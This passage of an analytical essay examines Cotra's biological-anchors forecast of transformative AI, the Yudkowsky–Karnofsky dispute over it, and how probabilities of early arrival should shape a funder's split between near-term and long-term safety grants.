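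So far the evidence favors Karnofsky on this point. The leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent. In February Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that nothing on the scale of Yudkowsky's paradigm shift had happened, and that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, had mostly held. Developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its actions succeed, and now let models reason at length before answering. Alexander called this use of computation at run time one of only two kinks in the history of AI, but didn't consider it a new paradigm.

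But Yudkowsky had set a lower bar than that. His example of a possible next step was mixture of experts, which he counted as ordinary deep learning. It builds a large network from smaller parts so that developers needn't train the whole thing at once. He said that even a shift this small would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut costs by more than half every two years. He also said he didn't expect mixture of experts to succeed, but it is now common in large language models. Algorithms as a whole have become about three times as efficient each year, which is faster than his threshold, and developers achieved this without abandoning neural networks.

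Alexander reached a similar verdict. He read Yudkowsky as arguing that either deep learning would pay off quickly, or it would be slow and somebody would invent a replacement before 2050, and he thinks the first has turned out to be true. On this reading, the argument is very close to Karnofsky's upper bound, since Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both expected AI to arrive by the expensive route or by something cheaper. They disagreed about how soon the cheaper methods would come, and about whether the expensive one would work if they didn't.

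The guess about GPT-4 is hard to check. Yudkowsky wrote that the enlarged design would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better" more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-4, so he was also guessing what GPT-4 would be able to do. His guess concerned the exact GPT design, trained with the techniques of 2021 and enlarged to 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, so it isn't settled by the fact that today's models are far better than the real GPT-4. Training that model would take at least 10²⁹ FLOP by Cotra's figures, hundreds of times as much as the largest runs of early 2026, and nobody has tried it.

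The models that overtook GPT-4 also used reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time, so we can't tell from them how far the original method would have gone alone. Someone on Yudkowsky's side could say that developers needed these additions because plain scaling was reaching its limits. But Karnofsky's modified version allowed for innovations of this kind. That version has done well since 2021, because systems fairly similar to GPT have kept improving, though they haven't yet transformed the economy.

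### The burden of proof

Karnofsky reached his median of 2060 by lowering his intuitive probability. He would have been mildly surprised if TAI weren't developed by then, which for him usually means a 60–65% chance that it would be. He wrote down 50% because he thought such a claim carried a burden of proof that was "significant though not overwhelming". Cotra's model passes 50% in 2052, so this adjustment accounts for most or all of the difference between her median and his. He said that they both tended to adjust in this direction, but that he did so more.

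The size of the burden depends on a person's starting view. Karnofsky saw the report as a tool for moving people away from the ordinary feeling that TAI is far off and can be ignored. Another possible starting point was a colleague's work on "semi-informative priors." Cotra explained the idea to Filan by imagining someone who went to live in a cave in 1950, when AI research was beginning, and who knows only how much effort has gone into it since and that nobody has succeeded. That person has reason to doubt that success will come in any particular decade.

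But Karnofsky mostly used that work to argue that the burden was small. *Most Important Century*, his Cold Takes series on TAI, has a chapter on the question. In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he wrote that the semi-informative priors were basically a rebuttal to the idea of a "giant burden of proof", and that specific arguments for a date after 2100 were close to nonexistent. He had good reasons for thinking the burden wasn't giant, but he gave much less reason for the 10 to 15 percentage points he still took off.

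Cotra's report allows this step but gives no evidence for it. None of its inputs measures how extraordinary TAI would be, and if the brute-force date is an upper bound, the obvious correction is towards an earlier date. Cotra had already counted the report's specific reasons for delay, such as missing data and slow regulation, when she decided to treat the bound as a central estimate. A further adjustment for general caution may therefore count some of the same worries twice. Yudkowsky's argument that uncertainty favours no particular date also applies here.

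One commenter on the *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that people who predict early transformative AI may bear the burden of proof in a debate about forecasts, but that when the question is what to do, those who propose waiting should have to show that waiting is safe. Karnofsky, whose median forecast was then almost 40 years away, agreed. He said he often acted as though there were 10 to 15 years left, partly because he thought his actions would make more difference if transformative AI came that soon.

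### What the bound leaves open before 2036

The 18% chance that somebody can afford the brute-force route by 2036 is a minimum for the chance of TAI by then, and the true figure could be much higher. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that some cheaper method, independent of anything in the model, produces TAI by that date. The chance that at least one of the two succeeds is 1 − (0.82 × 0.70), or about 43%. This overstates the effect a little, because Cotra's anchors already cover some unknown methods. Still, a person could accept every number in her report and think TAI by 2036 nearly as likely as not.

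Karnofsky's range of 10% to 50% for 2036 allows for this. He needed other arguments to rule out a higher probability. One, which comes from the report, was that there wouldn't be enough computation by 2036 if long tasks turned out to need long training. He added that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm in that time. He also thought the model slightly understated the case for AI arriving early, because profitable AI could attract investment that would speed up further progress.

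Cotra was least sure about the forecast's early years, which interested Open Philanthropy most. She told Filan that she had more confidence in the median than in any other result. Giving all the anchors equal weight made little difference to the chance of TAI within 30 years, but quite a large difference to the chances within five or ten.

She did make one argument directly against early dates. If TAI were as cheap as the lifetime anchor implied, she argued, somebody would already have built it. She applied a weaker version of this argument to training costs of up to about $30 billion in 2020. People who expected TAI within about five years complained that she was dismissing their view in advance, and she conceded that she "sort of" was. She also expected lucrative applications to appear well before TAI. Without such assumptions, she thought, her dates would have been at least five years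 earlier, and perhaps ten.

This is a fair argument against TAI being very cheap to train, but it rules out less of the early period than it seems to. At 2020 prices, $30 billion would have bought about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is well below 10³⁰ FLOP, so the absence of TAI in 2020 was no evidence against a requirement of that size. A 10³⁰ FLOP run would become affordable after about 18 years on Cotra's long-run assumptions, but in less than seven at the growth rate measured since.

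In December 2021, Karnofsky conceded the main point to Yudkowsky. He agreed that if people had separate reasons to expect TAI soon, the report gave them no argument for changing their minds. It could help them judge the older forecasts that compared computers with brains, but he guessed that Yudkowsky had no interest in defending those. His own case against short timelines was mostly that he hadn't heard strong arguments for them and that the burden of proof was on their proponents.

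Karnofsky suspected that Yudkowsky's real annoyance was with people who told him to move his dates towards Open Philanthropy's, and said he sympathised. Yudkowsky had recently met an effective altruist who was puzzled, and even offended, that he hadn't done so. Yudkowsky agreed that Open Philanthropy itself had never made this argument.

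## How a timeline forecast should affect what a funder pays for

A funder has to consider both how likely TAI is in each period and how much an extra dollar would achieve if TAI arrived then. The critics argued mostly about the likelihood. Even if they were right and Cotra's dates were twenty years too late, that wouldn't prove that funders spent too little on scenarios where TAI arrives soon.

### Probability times advantage

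Let p be the probability that TAI arrives by 2036. Call work aimed at those near-term worlds early work, and work aimed at a later arrival later work. Let m be the advantage of early work, meaning how much more a dollar of it achieves if TAI comes early than a dollar of later work achieves if TAI comes late. The expected value of a dollar is then p × m for early work and 1 − p for later work, so early work is the better buy when

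p > 1 ÷ (1 + m)

The numbers in this example are invented. If m is 3, the threshold is 25%. A funder who thinks p is 10% should then choose later work, and one who thinks it is 40% should choose early work, so the choice depends on the forecast. If m is 10, the threshold is about 9%, and both funders should choose early work even though they disagree about dates.

Few funders would put all their money into one period, because the best grants go first and each further dollar achieves less. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of value, the best share for early work is

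early share = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

| Chance of TAI by 2036 (invented) | Advantage of early work (invented) | Better single choice | Best early share with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | Later work | 25% |
| 40% | 3 | Early work | 67% |
| 10% | 10 | Early work, narrowly | 53% |
| 40% | 10 | Early work | 87% |

Under the same assumption, a funder that spends 25% of its money on early work because of a bad forecast, when 67% would have been right, does about as much good as one that divides its money correctly but has a third less. A foundation with billions of dollars would waste a lot this way, though much less than if it ignored one of the periods.

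The median doesn't appear in either formula. Two forecasters could both have a median of 2050, while one gives a 5% chance of TAI by 2036 and the other gives 35%. If m is 3, the first should spend 14% on early work and the second 62%. A third forecaster with a median of 2040 but only a 10% chance by 2036 should spend 25%, less than half of the second forecaster's share, even though the third's median is ten years earlier.

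Both formulas treat everything after 2036 as a single period, which slightly understates the case for early work. Cotra's model gives an 18% chance of TAI by 2036, a 60% chance between then and 2100, and a 22% chance of no TAI by 2100, in which case safety work achieves little this century. On her numbers, early work is the better choice if m is above 3.3 when that 22% is left out, or above 4.6 when it is included.

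Cotra's own estimate of the chance of TAI by 2036 fell and then rose. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, she said she would have guessed 20% or 25% before the project. Afterwards she put it at 12% to 15%, a little below her model's 18%. With m at 3, that change lowers the recommended early share from 43–50% to 29–35%. Her 2022 update to 35% would raise it to 62%. The foundation's actual spending may have differed from these recommended shares.

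The report did make one person at the foundation, Cotra, less inclined to expect TAI by 2036, which supports the critics. But she also said the work made TAI feel more real and left her more frightened. She had thought of TAI as a sudden event that might or might not happen, and now pictured AI getting steadily better for years beforehand.

### Why a dollar might go further if TAI comes early

Nobody can look up the value of m, but two researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute studied what determines it several years before Cotra's report. One of them, the philosopher Toby Ord, asked in 2014 when people should do different kinds of work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. He thought most direct research was better left until later, because people foresee the distant future less clearly than the near future. Somebody might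 spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was worse, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He found it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Training, recruiting and choosing a better direction are worth more if they happen early. Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement could eventually produce a hundred hours of work, but that takes time. If a movement grows by 20% a year, an hour of recruiting becomes about two and a half hours of work after five years and about 240 after thirty. Ord expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined. The surveys he used gave human-level AI a 50% chance by about 2040 or 2050, so he recommended concentrating on growth and training for the next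 decade.

Ord later added a note to his essay because Owen Cotton-Barratt had given him a reason to do some direct research sooner. If TAI arrives in 2035, only people who worked on safety before then can have helped. If it arrives in 2070, researchers will have had several more decades to work on the problem, in a richer world where it probably gets more attention. An extra researcher today is therefore a much larger part of the total effort if TAI comes early. Ord agreed that this effect could be large.

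Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the argument into a formula. Nobody knows whether making AI safe will take a hundred years of one researcher's time or a hundred thousand. If the answer could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of success, so the value of one more year's work is inversely proportional to the total. This gives

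early value ÷ later value = [p(early) ÷ p(later)] × [n(early) ÷ n(later)] × [r(later) ÷ r(early)]

where p is the probability of each period, n is how useful present work is for it, and r is the total effort the problem will have received by the time somebody needs the answer. The last two ratios multiplied together are m.

This assumes that work done today doesn't attract any more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite, that 1% more work now means 1% more work from then on. It replaces the last two ratios with a single one, for how much work people have already done on each problem. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from a few colleagues at the institute, treating the next 20 years as early and the following 50 as later:

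| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Usefulness of present work, early to later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total effort, later to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Past effort, later to early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With median estimates, the first model makes early work about 3.3 times as valuable as later work (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). The second gives a ratio of 0.66 (0.22 × 3), so later work is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was in between, and tentatively concluded that people might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon. The inputs were very uncertain, and the first model's ratio ranges from 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every term to 153 with the highest.

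In the simple rule, m is 15 in the first model and 3 in the second. If TAI is certain to come in one of the two periods, early work is therefore the better choice when the probability of TAI in the earlier period is above about 6% in the first model and 25% in the second. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% by 2036 was already above the first threshold but did not reach the second.

Cotra's figures can go into the same formulas, although her periods are slightly different. With her 2020 model, the first ratio is 0.30, which puts early work ahead by 4.5 to 1 in the first model and slightly behind in the second, at 0.9 to 1. With her 2022 odds, the ratio is at least 0.54, and early work is ahead in both models, by at least 8 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. So the mistake about dates didn't affect which kind of work was better for somebody who believed the first model, but it did for somebody who thought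 the main purpose of safety work was to attract more of it.

The advantage of early work also shrinks as people act on it. In the first model, a 3.3-to-1 advantage disappears once early work receives 3.3 times as much effort in total. A small donor can ignore this, but a foundation that supplies much of the field's money cannot, because its own grants change m.

### Work that pays off in both periods

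Many grants help in both periods, not just one as assumed so far. A researcher who learns to study today's models may still be useful in 2050, and a year-long training course can produce useful people by 2036.

Ord (2026) returned to the timing question in *Broad Timelines*, twelve years after his first essay. In the most detailed reply, a commenter said most people should concentrate on short timelines. The commenter put the chance of AI fully automating its own research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They also argued that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes soon.

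This makes a big difference to the threshold. With m again at 3, the threshold falls from 25% to 14% if early work keeps half the value of later work when TAI comes late, and later work is useless when TAI comes early. It rises to 40% if later work keeps half the value of early work when TAI comes early, and early work is useless when TAI comes late. Cotra's estimates for 2036 ranged from 12% to 35% between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely between these two thresholds. Her change of mind could therefore matter less than whether a particular grant would be useful in both cases.

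The commenter gave three other reasons to think m is large. It is easier to plan for a world that hasn't changed much, which is Cotton-Barratt's nearsightedness term. People may also think with less bias about a nearby problem. And TAI is more dangerous if it comes soon, so there is more to prevent. But greater danger raises the value of safety work only if the work can still change the outcome. If TAI came so soon that a catastrophe was almost certain whatever anyone did, an extra dollar would achieve very little.

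Lack of time also counts against early work. In his first essay, Ord mentions serial depth, the number of stages that people must finish one after another, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Hiring twice as many researchers doesn't halve the time a long chain of discoveries takes. Ord was less sure of this than of anything else in the essay, and the business examples he knew of suggested delays of only a couple of years. Still, a grant for research that needs twenty years has no value if TAI arrives in ten, however neglected the problem is.

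But the chance that a project pays off too late is easy to exaggerate. Ord estimated in *Broad Timelines* that a new book takes about five years to have an effect, and gave TAI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had without that risk. On the same reasoning, a project that would pay off in 2036 kept 82% of its value by Cotra's 2020 model and 65% by her 2022 odds. A drop from 82% to 65% rarely turns an excellent grant into a bad one. A funder should therefore have moved most of its money to scenarios in which TAI arrives soon only if the money would have achieved unusually much there.

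### When to spend the money

A funder must also decide whether to spend now or save. This is separate from deciding how soon a grant should produce results, since a foundation can spend money today on students who won't be senior researchers until 2045. Ord noted that money in ordinary investments might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while the labour gained through recruiting could grow faster for a time. Both are good reasons to wait for results, as long as they come before TAI.

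Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy tried to estimate how much good its last dollar would do, so that it could fund grants that would do more good than that and turn down the rest. If TAI comes early, the last useful dollar comes early too, because money left after the important decisions are over does no good for AI safety. A higher chance of TAI by 2036 therefore makes saving less valuable, which lowers the standard a grant has to meet today. But Cotra found the value of the last dollar very hard to estimate and had turned to looking for more projects worth funding.

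The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* treats this as a scheduling problem for effective altruist funders as a whole, and concludes that they should probably have been spending more. It estimates that the money available to them grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. If that had continued, far more money would have been available for problems that arose later, which is one of the main reasons for thinking m is high. But the growth wasn't guaranteed. One of the two funders the paper names is the FTX Foundation, whose money vanished when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

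### What doubt does to a forecast

People who assign a high probability to AGI arriving soon are often told to lower it because they might be wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character named Humbali presses a mathematical version of this argument on Yudkowsky. A person who expects AGI well before 2050 puts more probability on each of the next few years than Cotra does, so their distribution has lower entropy, a measure of how spread out the probability is. Humbali concludes that if they admit they might be mistaken, they should spread the probability out more, and that this must move their median later.

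When Yudkowsky gives the example of a median 50,000 years away, Humbali retreats to saying that a median about thirty years away is as uncertain as anyone can reasonably be. Humbali thinks everybody else should fall back on that median to the extent that they doubt their own views. Yudkowsky replies that it is just another guess, based on reasoning he has already rejected, and that doubting his own guess gives him no reason to move towards that one in particular.

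He allows for error in both directions around his best guess, and he pushes his dates back a little because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects. That is a good reason for a later date because it is evidence about which way he tends to be wrong, and Humbali never offers such evidence.

Yudkowsky's argument is correct, and it also applies to funders with long timelines. A foundation might put p at 10% but see a one in four chance that its critics, who say 70%, understand the subject better. Its overall probability is then 25% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 70%), which is the threshold when m is 3, so it goes from clearly preferring later work to being indifferent. A funder who believes 50% and gives equal weight to Cotra's 18% ends up at 34%, and should still choose early work.

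Yudkowsky rejected this kind of averaging as a general rule. He said that arguments could move him, but that the mere existence of people who disagreed was not an argument. In 2026 Ord took nearly the opposite view, that when informed people keep disagreeing, a forecast should be a distribution wide enough to include most of their views. His own had a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to 100 years. Ord's approach seems more sensible for a foundation that has to rely on other people's expertise. Yudkowsky was confident that he could tell which experts were wrong, but a funder that can't check independently has much less reason to be.

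### Planning for two years' warning

Yudkowsky's most practical advice, near the end of the dialogue, is that people without private insight into timing should adopt a general policy that doesn't depend on more than two years' warning, or even that much if they aren't paying close attention. He bases this on the first aeroplane flight and the first nuclear weapons. Two years before each, he says, some people still thought it was fifty years away, while others had announced it decades too soon.

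Yudkowsky was describing how much warning to expect, which is different from how much time is left. Taking him literally, and funding only work that produces results within two years, would be a terrible policy. If Cotra's 18% is spread evenly over the sixteen years from 2020, the chance of TAI in any two-year period is a little over 2%, and even a 40% chance by 2036 would raise it to only 5%. A foundation that always acted as though it had two years left would keep funding quick projects and never train anybody.

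Read that way, the advice rules out spending on recruiting and education now and switching to urgent research when TAI looks close. Finding good people, setting up an organisation and doing several years of research won't fit into two years. A funder who follows this advice has to pay for some early work before there is any sign that it is needed, and accept that most of it may turn out to have been unnecessary. Slow projects should also begin now, because a funder won't know when the last good moment to start them has come.

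Cotton-Barratt suggested that, if time may be short, some of the early work could aim to solve the safety problem for one particular kind of AI, without waiting for a method that covers every design. In 2020 that would have meant choosing large neural networks, which would have been the right choice. A funder could also pay people to draft emergency plans and keep some money available to spend quickly, so that two years would be long enough to do something useful.

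A funder could also pay for work that would give people more warning of dangerous AI. Cotra told Filan that this work was important and rather neglected, and that she didn't think it at all obvious that people would get no warning. She wanted researchers to look for measurements that could trigger an agreed response, such as pausing a project until somebody had solved a particular problem. The trigger might be a model becoming good enough at AI research, or understanding too much about its own training. She could easily invent thresholds, such as the first model to earn a billion dollars in a year, but doubted that anyone would act on them. Developers would have to believe that crossing a threshold meant real danger, so the work involved persuading them as much as doing research.

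On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Cotra also predicted that AI systems would start failing in fairly important jobs before any failure was catastrophic, and that a bad enough incident would get everyone's attention. She thought this would probably help Open Philanthropy, which was struggling to find people who shared its view of the problem. If she was right, and transformative AI arrives late, much of the safety effort will come from people who join after the first accidents, so money spent before then is worth more. A warning is also more useful if somebody has already worked out how to respond. Cotra noted that governments reacted to COVID-19 far more strongly than she had expected, but not always sensibly.

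### Spreading the bets

Open Philanthropy already had a general argument for not spending everything on its best guess. When explaining why it funds causes as different as animal welfare and global poverty, it estimated that giving ten times as much money to one of its causes might do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten causes, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best cause does 10 units of good (2 × 5), while dividing it equally does 14 (5 + 9).

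The foundation was writing about causes and moral views, but the same arithmetic applies to dates for TAI. With returns that diminish at that rate and m at 3, raising p from 10% to 40% raises the best early share from 17% to 73%, compared with 25% to 67% under logarithmic returns. A funder with reasonable doubts about p should therefore put money in both periods. The foundation also pointed out that hiring staff in several areas makes it easier to expand one of them after a change of mind. This is very useful to a funder whose probability of TAI by 2036 might double in two years, as Cotra's did.

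The foundation added that spreading money stops making sense if one option is many times better than the rest. Anyone who believed that p and m were both high would think early work was that much better. With p at 40% and m at 10, the best early share is 87%. Spreading money also doesn't mean dividing it equally, so a funder can't defend a small early share just by saying that it has a portfolio.

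Cotton-Barratt noticed a bias that could keep the early share too low. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, the people who prepare for it will look foolish 99 times out of 100, even if preparing was the right decision. It is hard to ask somebody to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste of time. Cotton-Barratt also saw a possible bias the other way, since people like close, concrete problems, but guessed that the fear of looking silly was stronger.

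By 2026 Ord was more worried that specialists would focus too much on short timelines than too little. In August of that year he told Wiblin that work on short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still argued for a balanced portfolio. In *Broad Timelines* he wrote that governments and universities were doing too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people already working on AI risk were hedging strongly against one and might even be betting on it. He guessed that if someone's best project would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time after they accounted for timelines.

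Another commenter on the post doubted that the specialists were hedging well. This commenter had seen almost no research on how to solve AI problems other than alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) if time was short. The specialists could be spending heavily on alignment in case advanced AI arrives soon, while treating the other problems as though they had decades to solve them.

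## The charge that the forecast controlled grants, and the insiders' answers

Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue attacked the forecast but hardly mentioned grants. He made the charge about funding explicit in his post of 20 December 2025. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in general, especially those at Oxford, had reached bad beliefs about AI through invalid reasoning, let those beliefs control funding, and promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He had been saying this in private, felt guilty that nobody had had a chance to answer, and asked insiders to correct him before he wrote a fuller account.

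He had two beliefs in mind. One was that AGI was probably 30 or more years away, and his example was Cotra's report. The other was that AI had less than a 10% chance of ruining humanity's future. His example was Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which split the catastrophe into stages and multiplied their probabilities to get a risk of about 5%. Yudkowsky calls this the Multiple Stage Fallacy, because almost anything looks unlikely if you divide it into enough stages. In a hypothetical case, six stages at 60% each come to about 5%.

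A funder who expects AI to arrive late will choose slower projects, while a funder who expects AI to be safe will spend less on all kinds of safety work.

### What staff told MIRI

Yudkowsky's most direct evidence is a conversation about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group he founded. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the foundation's view, that a worldview like the one in those reports would control MIRI's chances of funding, and that MIRI should address its premises if it wanted money. He gives no names or date, and says that as an outsider he didn't engage much with what he already considered a lost cause.

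Nobody who replied denied that this conversation took place, and it is easy to believe. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview about his blog series, Karnofsky connected the series to a longer project at the foundation, whose longtermist team felt it was making very large decisions. Outside the foundation, a February 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten also described the report as likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

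Still, a funder that tells applicants which assumptions its reader will start from isn't necessarily turning anyone down because of them. MIRI may also have had a reputation problem unrelated to timelines. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post had heard that academics whom the foundation consulted dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that staff feared for their own credibility. The commenter added that the foundation could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. The first claim is a rumour, but if either is right, MIRI's reputation cost it money.

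Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that people with shorter timelines, or a more pessimistic view of the risk, had been able to direct substantial amounts of money, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count tolerating dissent inside the organisation, inviting dissenters to give talks, or letting mid-level staff post on a forum.

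He was also unimpressed by public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared them to a scene on a sinking ship, where someone is shouting at the passengers to get to the lifeboats. As a few start to listen, a man in an expensive suit stands up and announces that his own analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

Yudkowsky would count only opinions from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of the thread, he wrote that he thought the foundation had settled on whichever opinions drew the best mix of reactions from people it cared about. By his reasoning, holding short timelines after ChatGPT proved nothing, because the release had made a once-scorned view respectable.

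This test excludes Cotra's update of August 2022. A few months before ChatGPT's release, she moved her median to 2040, only 18 years away. She published it as a personal view on a forum, so we can infer little from it about who controlled the money. But it counts against the theory that opinions at the foundation changed only after the social penalty had gone.

### Where the money was aimed

Rohin Shah, now at DeepMind, accepted Yudkowsky's description of the foundation's beliefs. He wrote that if you had to ascribe beliefs to the foundation around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin. He had seen some evidence of this himself that was not public.

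But he didn't think these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research. He said people almost always want to act as if timelines are shorter and the risk is higher, because those are the scenarios they can most easily influence. He didn't know whether the foundation had refused to fund attempts to persuade the public that AI was close and dangerous, but he remembered few such projects being ready for funding in 2020.

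Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research went further. He thought most of the foundation's spending on AI safety was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than in the beliefs Yudkowsky described. He thought a foundation that did whatever was best if AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10% would have made very different grants.

He also found it odd to ask how much influence a belief had, since funders direct money at particular scenarios. Every staff member could have thought early AI unlikely and still directed most of the money at that scenario, if they thought a dollar would do much more good there.

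As evidence, Shlegeris cited Karnofsky's 2016 post on advanced AI, which Open Philanthropy describes as presenting arguments for a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area even without this view, but that the view was important for giving it such a high priority. The post is much better evidence than anyone's memory because he wrote it years before the dispute. It shows that the foundation gave AI safety more attention and money because transformative AI might arrive early, but not how staff divided the money between quick projects and slow ones. Shlegeris also admitted that he had backed up only some of his claims.

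The foundation's position also looks different by the standards of the time. Ord's *Broad Timelines* quotes Helen Toner as saying that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant roughly 10 to 20 years, and people who held them argued for starting to prepare at once because preparation could take a long time. The foundation's median was longer, but it spent money for much the same reason. Shah thought this was one of its greatest strengths between 2016 and 2020. In his view, most people behaved as though AGI was far away, and the arguments for any date were poor, but the foundation saw a real chance of AGI within two decades and put a lot of effort into preparing for it.

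Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He replied to Shlegeris that whether the man in the suit deserves any credit depends on what would have happened without him. He thought the foundation imagined that even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously without it, and he wasn't sure this was true. By his account, ChatGPT ended the impasse, and the foundation's influence after that did more harm than good.

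Shlegeris asked whether this meant his evidence didn't matter to the claim Yudkowsky had asked people to contradict. The question was fair, because if most of the money went to early, dangerous scenarios, then a belief in late, safe AI didn't control it, regardless of how the foundation affected MIRI's standing. Shlegeris also thought the ship was a poor comparison, because for it to fit, the man in the suit would have to be one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly.

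This answers only part of the complaint. A funder who thinks early AI is unlikely and funds work on it as insurance may choose different projects from one who expects it. Yudkowsky thought that funding people "just in case" tended to produce papers that did more harm than good.

### Ten years, five years or three

Karnofsky, who oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, wrote in reply to Yudkowsky that he had cared a great deal about making the best grants for particularly short timelines. He had spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already doing the most important things in each case. A 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed to him like plenty of reason to act urgently.

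Karnofsky also rejected the idea that bad predictions prove bad decisions. A trader can make good decisions about whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk without working out a full probability distribution for its future price. Karnofsky often tried to do only as much forecasting as he needed to make good decisions.

He thought following the advice of people with short timelines would often have made the foundation's grants worse. Many of those with the shortest timelines wanted it to fund alignment research more aggressively and put less effort into policy. Others seemed to want to maximise the amount of money it gave out. He didn't wish the foundation had done more of this, even if AGI turned out to be a year away.

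This is a good defence against that particular advice. But somebody could have expected AGI by 2030 and still wanted more policy work and careful grants. To show that better dates wouldn't have helped, Karnofsky would have to compare what the foundation did with the best plan anyone could have made with those dates. He doesn't attempt this in his reply.

He now gives transformative AI a more than 50% chance of arriving by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so". In 2021, Cold Takes' *AI Timelines* put the chance by 2036 at more than 10%, and his current figure is above the top of the range he could sympathise with then. He granted that his earlier view might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change was, and he credited Kokotajlo with being closer to the truth.

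Karnofsky said in his defence that very few people had made equally specific statements that now look better. Yudkowsky's public statements had implied short timelines, but Karnofsky found them vague and hard to interpret. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and in December 2022 he tweeted that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. Another commenter took these to mean a median forecast between 2028 and 2030, while admitting that both were partly jokes. On that reading, Yudkowsky's forecast will beat Cotra's if an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy arrives before 2037, which the commenter thought was about 55% likely.

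Yudkowsky replied that his real answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew. He said he had called her dates too late only because people insisted that he say which way she was wrong.

Some people in the thread disputed that the 2050 forecast had failed. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra's definition of TAI was very demanding, and his own median date for meeting it was still around 2045. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody could call the timelines or the estimates of ruin "bad" yet, since neither AGI nor the disaster had happened.

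The evidence from before ChatGPT goes against Yudkowsky on the risk of ruin. In August 2022 Karnofsky, who was then running the foundation's AI work, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over, by which he meant odds below 10% or above 90%. He came close to being what Yudkowsky had asked for, a person with real power over grants who thought the risk was at least 10%. Yudkowsky objected that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Another commenter thought Karnofsky had plainly meant something catastrophic. Karnofsky endorsed a commenter's account of his view and said he would now lower the top of the range to around 50%.

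### People who expected AI sooner

The claim about Oxford fared worst. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread under Yudkowsky's post, Toby Ord described an exercise he had run in 2017 with well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Each person drew a curve of how likely they thought AGI was by each year, without seeing anyone else's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value was 2034, then 17 years away, and only two were more than 18 years away.

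Ord read from the saved curves, so his evidence doesn't depend on memory. But the sample is small, it doesn't include the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, and the people in it didn't decide how Open Philanthropy spent its money. The exercise shows that Yudkowsky was wrong about what a prominent group at Oxford believed, which is only one part of his charge.

The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had named as an example of the Oxford view, said he had been wrong about timelines in 2017 but that people should not treat him as representative of his colleagues. He remembered the period as the "Great AI Timelines Scare". DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had alarmed people, and a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing that AGI was five years away. He thought those researchers were remarkably right about the importance of scale but predicted AGI much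 too early. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, and his impression was that people around the foundation generally expected it sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

Another recollection supports both sides. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's post remembered a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with the foundation or advised it on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous.

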